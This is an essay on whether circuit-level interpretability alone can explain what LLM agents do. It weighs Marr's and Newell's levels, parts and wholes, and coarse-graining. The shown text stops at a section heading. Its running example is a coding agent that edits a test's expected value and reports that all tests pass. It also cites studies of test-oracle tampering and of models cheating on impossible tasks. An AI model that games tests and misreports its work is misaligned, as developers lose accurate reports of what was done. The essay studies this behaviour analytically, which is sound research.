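# Levels of explanation for AI agents: whether circuits alone can explain what an agent does

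## Agents, circuits and what has to be explained

An AI agent is a language model that reads a description of a situation, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and acts again, often for dozens of steps. Each step is arithmetic inside a neural network, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of that arithmetic do what. They have had some clear successes on short, fixed inputs. It is an open question whether combining such results would explain what an agent does over a whole task, or whether the explanation also needs concepts like *goal*, which describe the agent's behavior across many steps.

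In an invented example, a developer gives a coding agent a program with one failing test and asks it to make the test pass. The test expects an invoice total of 10.13, but the program returns 10.12. The agent runs the test, reads the error and opens the function that does the rounding. It changes the rounding rule, and two other tests break. It undoes the change, tries a different number format, looks through a library's documentation, and adds a special case, then removes it. After thirty steps like these, the agent opens the test file, replaces 10.13 with 10.12, runs everything again and reports that all tests pass.

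Real agents do this too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists the behaviour as "test-oracle tampering", which means changing whatever is used to judge correctness, such as a test, a snapshot or an expected output. In one example, the agent acknowledges a constraint on modifying tests, then writes a new file into the test directory anyway.

One way to explain the edit is to go through the steps in order and identify, for each, which parts of the network turned the text the model had read into the text it wrote. Another is to say that the agent was trying to make the test pass and had run out of honest ways to do it. The second explanation is shorter, and most people would give it first, but it may be only a manner of speaking. To judge whether it is, we need some idea of what a successful step-by-step explanation looks like.

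### Inside a forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A command of forty tokens takes forty forward passes, and the invented agent's thirty-odd steps take thousands.

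Within a pass, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the rule, which in slightly different letters reads:

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(rₖ₋₁)

Layer *k* computes an update (F) from the running list (r) and adds it to the list. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. Because the layers add to the list instead of overwriting it, an early layer's contribution can survive to the end, and a researcher can ask what each layer contributed.

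A feature is a direction or pattern in these activations that represents something, such as a concept or a property of the input. Single neurons usually make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The common view is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing the pattern represents. Here it always means the pattern. The distinction will matter for goals, since "a passing test" can mean either a state of the developer's program or something in the network that represents that state.

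A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found an unusually complete one. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the connections to zero, and examined how such a model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

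Gao and colleagues then tested this account in two ways. When they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, the model still did the task almost perfectly, but when they froze only the circuit's nodes, performance collapsed. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task. However, finding such a small circuit required a specially trained sparse model. Ordinary models with the same overall performance needed circuits about sixteen times as large, and even in the sparse models, interpreting one circuit by hand took a researcher roughly a day.

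Most networks do not come so neatly pruned, and the usual way to find out which parts matter is activation patching: replacing activations in one run with those from another to see which of them change the output. In van Duijn and colleagues' example, one run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Paris*, and a second run has the Colosseum in the prompt and no longer gives that answer. The researcher copies the activation of a single component from the first run into the second and measures how much of the probability of *Paris* comes back:

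effect = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Here "clean" is the run with the Eiffel Tower, "corrupted" is the run with the Colosseum, and "patched" is the Colosseum run with the copied activation. An effect near 1 means this component is enough to carry the information, and an effect near 0 means restoring it alone does almost nothing.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a similar swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" step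 to reach its answer. However, their tracing runs on an approximate copy of the model, and they report that it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Probing and steering take less work than finding a circuit, and neither requires one. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. With enough recorded runs, a researcher could train a probe to detect when a coding agent is about to touch a test file. A good score would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. Steering partly closes this gap because the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and watches whether the behaviour changes.

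Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used the same directions for both purposes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all of them. This gave a vector for each emotion, such as "desperate". Measuring how far the activations point along a vector uses it as a probe, and adding it to the activations steers the model. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a result close to the invented case. The model faced coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one of them, the "desperate" signal rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat had passed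 the tests. Across a set of such tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

### The loop around the network

The quotation marks and the capital of Texas are questions about a text that stays put. An agent's text grows, partly through the agent's own doing. Write *o* for an observation, *h* for the history that the model reads, *a* for an action, *e* for the state of the environment and *t* for the step. With small changes to the notation of Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, the agent loop is:

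hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = f(eₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = g(eₜ₊₁)

A rule *u* updates the history with the last action and the new observation. The agent draws each action at random (the sign ~) from a distribution π that depends on the history. The action changes the environment, and part of the changed environment becomes the next observation. For the invented agent, *e* is the state of the program's files and *o* is mostly the output of the test runner. The full sequence of contexts, actions and observations in one run is a trajectory.

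An action is itself a string of tokens, y₁ to yₙ, so its probability is a product with one forward pass behind each factor:

π(aₜ | hₜ) = p(y₁ | hₜ) × p(y₂ | hₜ, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | hₜ, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A policy, usually written π, is a rule, which may be probabilistic, that gives an action for each situation or history. Every agent has a policy in this sense, so saying that an agent has one doesn't explain what it does. Whether a short description of the policy can explain something is part of the dispute.

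The network supplies only the probabilities. The rule *u* belongs to the scaffold, the software around the model that runs the loop, calls tools and controls what stays in the context. Van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness and define an agent of this type as "LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. If the scaffold drops old messages at step twenty to save space, the model at step thirty-one has no record of what it tried at step five, even though the network hasn't changed. The tools, here an editor and a test runner, carry out the actions written in the model's output. Sampling also happens outside the network, so two runs with the same context and probabilities can draw different tokens and then diverge. The environment determines what an action achieves. If the developer had made the test file read-only, the same network would have produced a different trajectory.

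The network's weights normally stay the same throughout a run, and the model keeps no memory of its own between steps. Software may store activations from earlier text, but only to avoid recomputing them. Step twelve can therefore affect step thirty-one only through the context or the files. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Their emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant at the current point in the text, and they found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the activations, though the model can still keep track of one by attending to earlier positions. An agent that seems to pursue one aim for thirty steps may likewise be reconstructing that aim from the text in every forward pass.

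What an agent does therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the environment together. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which language models failed to coordinate until a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A researcher who looked only for a coordination circuit in the bare model might have looked in the wrong place.

### Two theses

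The chaining thesis is the claim that circuit explanations of the individual steps, combined in order with facts about the environment, explain the trajectory. These facts must include the scaffold, the tools and the sampled tokens. Otherwise the thesis would fail trivially, because no circuit contains the output of a test runner.

The higher-level thesis is that some facts about trajectories can be explained only in terms of constructs such as goals, policies or attractors, which circuits implement. A goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about by different means as circumstances change. Researchers disagree about whether the system must also represent that outcome internally. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends towards and returns to after small disturbances. One might say that the invented agent's goal was a passing test, or that its policy was to repair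 the code while repairs still looked promising and then to change the test. One might even say that an edited test is an attractor, which the agent and its repository tend towards during any long run of failures.

The word "only" matters because someone who holds the chaining thesis can still find "goal" a handy abbreviation, and someone who holds the higher-level thesis can still expect a circuit explanation for every token. Both would look to the network and its context to explain why the agent wrote a particular token at step thirty-one. They differ over how to explain why it edited the test at all, when it could have reported that it was stuck. Suppose the developer runs the agent fifty times and forty runs end in an edited test, after different attempted repairs and at different steps. A chain of circuits for one run explains that run, but the two sides disagree about whether forty such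 chains also explain why there were forty.

There is little direct evidence so far. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulate what researchers know about five supposed capacities of language models, from linguistic understanding to consciousness, and separate evidence about behaviour from evidence about internal mechanisms. For agents studied in interaction, the table lists no evidence about mechanisms for any of the five capacities.

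### Producing, explaining, predicting

Arguments about agents often run together three questions: what produces the behaviour, what explains it, and what lets us predict or change it.

Both sides accept that the model's computation alone produces the edit. Given the context at step thirty-one, the weights fix the token probabilities and sampling draws the tokens. If the agent has a goal, the goal is not a separate cause acting on the computation from outside. This is already part of the higher-level thesis, on which circuits implement the goal. Saying that it is "all just computation" therefore does not support the chaining thesis over the higher-level thesis.

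A complete log of the activations in every forward pass would record how the edit came about, but it would not explain the edit, because nobody could use billions of numbers. An explanation has to be selective. According to Williams and colleagues, a mechanistic explanation identifies the entities and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon, and those parts can have mechanisms of their own. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event while another explains it by ion channels, and both can claim to be describing the mechanism. Williams and colleagues conclude that no level is privileged and that the useful one depends on what the researcher wants to find out. This answers the objection that higher-level explanations must be less real. It does not establish the higher-level thesis, because a level can be legitimate and still add nothing that the chain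 of circuits leaves out.

Developers can predict and control what an agent does without being able to explain it. A probe that flags upcoming test edits would let a developer stop them in time without understanding why they occur. An engineer can turn the "desperate" vector up or down, but this does not by itself show how that signal leads to the cheat. Aghzal and colleagues likewise concluded that they could detect web agents' mistakes early and often correct them, but not explain them.

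A good explanation does tend to lead to correct predictions, though. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models tracks the depth of nested lists in Python by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A probe trained on short lists would have given no reason to expect these mistakes.

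Anthropic's interpretation of its emotion experiments shows how easy it is to mix up the questions. The company argues that describing a model as acting "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern of activity with demonstrable effects on behaviour, and that researchers who refuse such vocabulary will miss things. A defender of chaining can reply that this pattern is a direction in the activations, and so is just another component of the chain. Defenders of the higher-level thesis can reply that nobody would have looked for that direction, or known what to call it, without first describing what the model does in psychological terms. The steering results are consistent with both replies, because they establish that the pattern affects the cheating but leave open at which level the explanation belongs.

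## Three meanings of "level"

The word "level" has at least three common meanings in this debate, and "above the circuit level" means something different under each. It can refer to the kind of question an explanation answers: what a system does and why, how it does it, or what it runs on. It can refer to parts and wholes, as when an attention head is part of a model, which is part of an agent. It can also refer to how finely or coarsely one describes the same thing. Showing that an agent's goal lies above its circuits in one of these senses does not show that it does in the other two.

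In *Levels* (2015), Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, warns against shifting from one sense of "level" to another. He suggests asking what the speaker is sorting into levels, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level.

### Marr's cash register

The best-known scheme comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In the book *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains it using the example of a supermarket cash register.

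At the computational level, we ask what the register does and why. It adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition, so we can say what the register must compute before we open it.

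The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. With decimal digits, it can add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Binary or Roman numerals would need different steps. The implementation level concerns the physical device that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Two programmers once built a tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

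Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms more convenient than others, but it usually leaves many to choose from. In the book's epilogue, Marr asks whether the levels are really independent and answers "Not really", but he considers the computational theory rather independent of the other two. He compares the formula ∇²G * I with a piece of retina and a silicon chip. The formula describes blurring an image I slightly with a filter G and then taking second derivatives of its brightness, which helps to find edges. The chip carries this out, and Marr believed that the retina roughly does too, although the two have almost nothing physical in common.

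### What one level cannot supply for another

Marr had two groups of researchers in mind. Neuroscientists recording from cells in the eye could explain by the wiring how each cell behaved, but not why the cells respond to small circular patches of the visual field, because that depends on what a good edge finder needs. In Marr's comparison, studying only neurons to understand perception is like studying only feathers to understand flight. Researchers in artificial intelligence were treating a program that did a task as a theory of the task, but often the only way to find out whether such a program could handle a new case was to run it.

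The complaint about programs can also be raised against the chaining thesis. Suppose someone had a complete chain of computations for the invented coding agent, from the first test run to the edited test file, but nobody knew what problem those computations were solving. The developer would have to run the agent on the next failing test to learn whether it would edit that one too. But this is a better objection to a log of activations than to a chain of circuits that researchers understand. Gao and colleagues understood their bracket-counting circuit well enough to predict mistakes on lists they had not yet tried.

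The computational level is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which algorithm a system uses. Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for combining the images from both eyes into a sense of depth. Both fit the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception counted against the first and supported the second. Similarly, "it was trying to make the test pass" fits both an agent that searches systematically through possible repairs and one that tries whatever the last error message suggests.

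Many later writers have taken Marr's computational level to be a statement of the function that a system computes, and nothing more. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this drops the "why", which one can answer only by looking at the system's environment. Their example is a network in the brainstem that receives signals for how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals for where they should point. It does so by integration:

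position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

The same equation holds for the eyes themselves, because the change in an eye's position is its velocity summed over time. Integration is therefore the right operation, and a network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would point the eyes in the wrong direction. Someone who examined only the network might discover that it integrates but would still not know why.

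For a coding agent, the environment includes the developer's request, the test runner, and arguably the conditions of its training. Suppose training rewarded the agent equally for passing tests by repairing the program and by editing the tests. That would be a large part of why the agent edits tests, but it is not a fact about any step of the run. The chaining thesis includes facts about the environment the agent acts in, but training ended before the run began. Defenders of the thesis can either add the training history to the chain or argue that where a disposition came from is separate from what happened in this run. The second reply is reasonable for a single trajectory, but weaker if the question is why agents of this kind edit tests at all.

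### Marr's levels in language models

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) proposed that interpretability researchers adopt the scheme, and worked through deception as an example. At the computational level, they ask what function deception serves in the model's overall behaviour, and what counts as success or failure. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they ask which circuits do this and whether the representations sit in one place or are spread through the network. They judged that most research so far had addressed implementation, that some had started on algorithms, and that the computational level remained underexplored.

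*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) begins at the computational level with the training objective, because people wrote it and so understand it. Language models first learn to predict the next token. From this, researchers predicted, without tracing a circuit, that the models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The paper reports tests of this prediction on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable sentences and 13% for improbable sequences of words.

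An agent's objective is harder to pin down. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because any choice of where to draw its borders needs an argument. The longer online version says a model could be computing the relations of meaning in text, replies that follow instructions, or the task a user has set. The invented agent's edit to the test is a failure if the computation is "do what the developer asked" and a success if it is "make the test pass". Marr's scheme requires an answer but provides no method for finding it.

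Marr's "goal of the computation" also differs from the kind of goal that the higher-level thesis ascribes to agents. The cash register has a goal in Marr's sense, a correct total, but it doesn't try another way of reaching that total if one of its keys sticks.

### Is a circuit an algorithm or an implementation?

Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. Ku and colleagues list them under implementation, beside the neural circuits that neuroscientists study, and so do He and colleagues. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also presents mechanistic interpretability as doing best at the implementation level. The longer version of *Three levels for large language model cognition* puts circuits on the algorithmic level and reserves implementation for processors and memory. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call research on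 circuits "algorithmic interpretation". They argue that without this research, we could say only that a model's algorithm is its forward pass, which is true of every such model, so we would learn nothing about any particular one.

Some of this is a disagreement about what counts as hardware. If artificial neurons correspond to the neurons in a brain, then a circuit made of them is an implementation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, instead treat the computer, with its logic gates, as the hardware. On that view the network is software, and a description of what its parts compute belongs at a higher level.

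The word "circuit" is also ambiguous. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that suffices to produce a given behaviour. Software can find such a part before anyone knows what its components are doing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets a higher standard for the field, which is to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes finding the components that matter from understanding the algorithm they carry out together. Gao and colleagues' account of the quotation-mark circuit provides both the components and the algorithm. The algorithm is to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end of the string. The particular neurons and attention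 head that do this are the implementation, and another model could follow the same steps with different components.

Marr once had a level that would fit many circuits better than either of these. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguished four levels, with "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the basic hardware. Mechanisms include adders, multipliers, and memories that one can search by address or by content. The available mechanisms influence the choice of algorithm. For example, an engineer with digital memory and fast adders will split a signal into its frequencies using a different procedure from an engineer with a laser and photographic plates. An attention head that finds an earlier token and copies information from it closely resembles a memory searched by content. *Vision* has only three levels, and perhaps part of the present dispute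 is about where to put mechanisms now that they have no level of their own.

Ku and colleagues concede that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurry in neural networks. But even if we count every circuit as an algorithm, each one explains only how the model produced some feature of its output in a single forward pass. Thousands of these explanations in sequence still don't amount to an algorithm for the task. If the agent followed the rule "repair the code while repairs look promising, then change the test", that rule would be an algorithm for the task, but no single forward pass would carry it out.

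### Parts and wholes

Marr's questions can be asked about an attention head, the model that contains it, or the whole agent. These three are on different levels in another sense, which Craver and Bechtel call levels of mechanism. A part is on a lower level than the whole if its activity contributes to what the whole does. The usual example is spatial memory. *Levels of mechanisms* puts an animal's ability to solve mazes at the top. Below that is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a map of the surroundings, then the connections between its neurons, which strengthen as the animal learns, and then the receptor molecules that start the strengthening. For an agent, the levels run from the attention head to the model, and then to the model together with its scaffold and environment.

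Marr's levels work differently, according to Craver, because they are ways of describing the same system. The hardware, in its working context, realises the algorithm, and the algorithm realises the computation, so fixing the whole system and its context fixes all three. A single part does not determine its whole in this way. The kidneys help regulate the salt balance of an animal's blood, but the balance can change while the kidneys' contribution stays the same. Likewise, a scaffold that drops old messages can change what the agent does while every circuit in the model works as before.

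The context matters on Marr's ladder as well. Craver points out that an algorithm for subtraction can carry out division if the numbers it receives are logarithms:

log(a / b) = log a − log b

A researcher who isolated a subtraction circuit could therefore describe its steps correctly and still be wrong about what the system uses it to compute.

The ladder of parts and wholes does not define a "circuit level" shared by all systems. Craver says only that two things are not on different levels if neither is part of the other. An attention head in one model and a test runner in another agent's scaffold meet this condition, but that tells us nothing interesting about them. In a reply to a critic, *Mechanisms and Emergence* (2015), Craver adds that there can be several equally correct ways to draw a mechanism's boundaries. For example, one researcher may count the developer's repository as part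 of the agent's mechanism while another treats it as part of the surroundings. Eronen, in *Levels of Organization*, finds this account of levels "fundamentally problematic" and would speak only of composition and scale instead. That would change little here, because the ladder from head to agent needs only the relation of part to whole.

People also use "higher" for relations of cause and effect. An agent that assigns work to other agents is above them in what Craver calls levels of control. Later layers of a network are higher in levels of processing, because they receive the output of earlier layers. In both cases, one thing acts on another. Craver finds it awkward to say that a whole and the organised activity of its parts act on each other. The movements of the heart's chambers make up the heartbeat rather than cause it. "The agent's goal made this circuit fire" is suspicious for the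 same reason if the goal is just what the model, scaffold and environment do together. But it makes sense if "the goal" means a line such as "I need to get this test passing", which the model wrote at step three and reads again at step thirty.

This ladder is easily confused with Marr's. He et al. argue for Marr's levels using the example of a flock of birds, where rules such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" will not show up in a study of one bird. But birds are parts of a flock, so the example is about parts and wholes, and Bechtel and Shagrir state that Marr was not writing about the emergence of larger wholes. The example also does little to weaken the chaining thesis. It would refute an attempt to explain a trajectory from the model alone, but the chaining thesis doesn't attempt that, and a flock's movements unsurprisingly follow from all the birds and how each responds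 to the others.

### Fine and coarse descriptions

Marr's example of a gas in a bottle doesn't fit neatly into either set of levels. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density rather than with a separate equation for each particle. The gas is all of its particles together, so both descriptions cover the same thing but include different amounts of detail.

A coarse description sorts fine states into groups and ignores the differences within each group. If x is a complete fine state, φ(x) is its group. Many fine states can belong to one group, which is called multiple realisation. Two systems in different groups must have different fine states.

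Most ways of grouping states are useless. A good one lets us predict the next coarse state from the present one without looking at the details. If F takes each fine state to the next, there should be a coarser rule G for which, at least approximately,

φ(F(x)) = G(φ(x))

Temperature and pressure often come close to this, but whether the left half of the bottle contains an odd or even number of particles does not, because this changes whenever a single particle crosses the middle. Craver discusses the philosopher William Wimsatt's proposal that regularity and predictability peak at certain sizes and fall off between them. If scientists found no such peaks, they might suspect that they had chosen the wrong variables. Craver notes that nobody has tested the proposal.

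Circuits are already a coarse description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes them as a "high-level abstraction" that captures how features work together, and it mentions an alternative that names no components. In the 1990s, researchers studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. They sorted these internal states into groups and described the network as a machine that moves between groups. A circuit explanation also leaves out most of the network's numbers, so people who rely on circuits cannot object to another description merely because it is coarse. The disagreement is over how much more detail can be left out before the explanation gets worse.

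Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from biology in which ignoring detail is useful. In many cells, two substances each suppress the other. In computer models, such a pair acts as a switch over a wide range of conditions. It turns on only when a signal is strong, and turns off only when the signal has become much weaker. Biologists who recognise the pattern can expect this behaviour whatever the two substances are. Without such patterns, Bechtel and Shagrir argue, researchers would have to simulate every mechanism separately.

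The higher-level thesis needs this kind of finding for agents. In the invented case, we could sort the fifty runs by how they ended and by a few facts from each run, such as how many repairs had failed. If those facts predicted when the agent edited tests across many sequences of circuits, and perhaps across different models, the coarse description would capture a pattern that is hard to see in one chain of circuits. The grouping would be more like counting particles in half a bottle if its predictions failed whenever the wording of an error message changed.

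### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started from the levels that computer engineers use. From the bottom up, these are devices, electrical circuits, logic circuits, registers that store and move bits, and programs that handle symbols. (The electrical circuits are unrelated to circuits in a neural network.) Newell proposed another level above the program, where the system is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. A single law governs this level: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

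Newell defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that this law yields the agent's behaviour. A goal is one kind of knowledge, about a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about. Some program must make the agent behave as if it had this knowledge, but no single structure inside the agent has to be the knowledge. Failing to find the goal in one place would therefore not refute a knowledge-level description.

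Newell denies that levels like this one are only abstractions, although this one resembles a very coarse grain because it describes the whole agent and leaves out the processing. We can describe any object by its mass, but we can describe a tangle of electronics as a logic circuit only if it behaves like one, and most don't. Whether a system has a knowledge level is therefore an empirical question, and Newell expected the answer could be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". Saying that an agent has a knowledge level is thus a stronger claim than saying it has a policy, since every agent has a policy.

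Newell also calls the knowledge level radically incomplete. His example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knows and wants, we could not work out which door she chose. Newell concludes that whole ranges of behaviour may be impossible to describe at this level, and that we can explain them only at the level of the program.

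The same difficulty arises with the coding agent. If its only goal is a passing test, and it knows from the start that it can edit the test file, then Newell's law allows the edit at step one. The law can't explain the thirty steps of honest repair unless the agent has a second goal, such as leaving the tests alone. But if the agent has both goals, the law doesn't determine what it does once the repairs have failed, so it can't explain why the edit came at step thirty-one, or why forty out of fifty runs ended that way. A defender of the higher-level thesis who relies on goals will also need either preferences between the goals or facts about the underlying processing.

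### Where circuits, policies, goals and attractors belong

The four constructs fall in different places on the three scales.

| | Marr's levels | Parts and wholes | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Algorithm, if it gives the steps; implementation, if it gives the components | Part of the model | Coarser than activations and single features |
| Policy | Computation: what the agent does in each situation | Belongs to the model with its scaffold | Omits the internals; fine if it lists every probability, coarse if it is a short rule |
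| Goal | Computation: part of what the agent does and why; also algorithm, if the model represents it | Belongs to the whole agent; a representation of it would be a part | Coarse: groups trajectories by outcome |
| Attractor | Computation, on one reading; implementation, on another | Usually belongs to the agent and environment together | Fine or coarse, depending on how one defines the states |

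The row for policies shows why people can agree that a policy is "above" the circuits and still disagree about whether it explains anything. The complete list of action probabilities for every possible history is above the circuits in Marr's sense, because it describes what the agent does without describing how. But the list is enormous and no easier to understand than the network. A description of the policy is coarser-grained than the circuits only if it is short.

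Goals appear twice in their row because the agent may have an internal representation of the outcome, which would be part of the model and could belong to a circuit. Finding such a representation would therefore not show that goals explain something circuits leave out. If none were found, the agent might still reliably reach the outcome by different routes.

Attractors are the hardest to assign to a level. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, puts descriptions of a system's path through its possible states on Marr's computational level, because they describe what the system is doing. Zednik does not count such a description alone as a mechanistic explanation, which must also show how the parts produce the path. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes levels for assessing consciousness in AI, treats the coupling between an organism and its environment as one of three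 things that Marr's implementation level combines. An attractor that exists only because an agent keeps reading the results of its own actions depends on this kind of coupling. It can therefore be at a higher level than every circuit when levels are ordered by parts and wholes, while a physicist would still call it a fact about the system's detailed dynamics.

Marr discusses a related case, the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions in depth. Marr thinks part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But few people would be satisfied with an account that didn't mention that the drawing has two plausible interpretations as a solid object. Similarly, if the invented agent and its repository do tend towards an edited test, the dynamics might explain why so many runs end there. We would still have to look at the task to understand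 why that state, rather than another, makes the failures stop.

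## The argument that chained circuits explain the whole trajectory

An agent's run contains nothing except forward passes, random draws, the scaffold's bookkeeping and the responses of the environment. The idea behind the chaining thesis is that if we understand each of these and how it leads to the next, there is nothing left to understand. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The model's weights, the context and the random draws in sampling fix each action.
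2. Circuit explanations explain how the weights turn the context into the probabilities behind that action.
3. The action, the scaffold and the environment fix the next context, in ways we can also explain.
4. Anyone who can explain every step of a process, and how each step leads to the next, can explain the whole process.

It follows that circuit explanations, joined in order with facts about the environment, explain the trajectory. The argument is about what such a chain would explain if researchers had one. Nobody has one for a working agent, and attempts to use circuit methods on agents have so far fallen well short.

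### A proof that explains very little

The first premise is true almost by construction. If θ stands for the weights and ξₜ for the random numbers that the sampler uses at step *t*, then

aₜ = A(θ, hₜ, ξₜ)

An engineer who had saved the random numbers and the starting files could replay the hypothetical coding agent's run up to the edited test. In practice, replays sometimes diverge because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, but the engineer could record that too. The randomness doesn't undermine the chaining thesis. Suppose that at step nine the model gives a 3% chance to opening the library's documentation, and the sampler picks it. Circuits can explain why the chance was 3%. There is no further reason why the sampler picked that option, and appealing to the agent's goals would not provide one.

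The second premise is much stronger, because a computation can determine an output without anyone understanding why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every neural network automatically comes with one explanation, which they call the "straightforward explanation". If the network computes a function f, and f(x) = y for some input x, this explanation is the trace of that computation, with every multiplication and addition written down. The trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y.

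Someone could do this for the coding agent by joining the traces of all its forward passes to the scaffold's log and the test runner's output. The result would be a complete proof that these weights, this request and these random draws lead to an edited test. But the trace would look much the same if the agent had repaired the rounding instead. Like a complete log of activations, it would show what produced the edit without explaining why the agent edited the test rather than repairing the rounding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that such explanations are typically not good ones, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say the same of a complete mathematical description, which would write the whole model as one enormous function.

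A circuit is supposed to improve on the trace by being shorter and easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They also require an explanation to match what happens inside the network layer by layer, which rules out one that reaches the right output by a different route.

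*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and trained to find the largest of several numbers. One can always prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every possible input. The researchers instead used what they knew about its mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and a less faithful interpretation gave a looser bound. This is a good sign for the second premise, because it shows that there is something measurable between a full trace and no explanation at all. But the result is about a toy model, and even there the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the attention heads copy.

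The claim that circuits can explain every step of a real agent's run therefore rests on an unproven assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, humans can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and in its weak version, most of it. They offer no argument that either version is true. Interpretability as a field may need only the weak version, but the chaining thesis needs something closer to the strong one, because a long run has many steps at which something important could be beyond human understanding.

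Researchers must also be able to tell a correct link from a plausible one. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation appeared valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent.

### What the environment would have done

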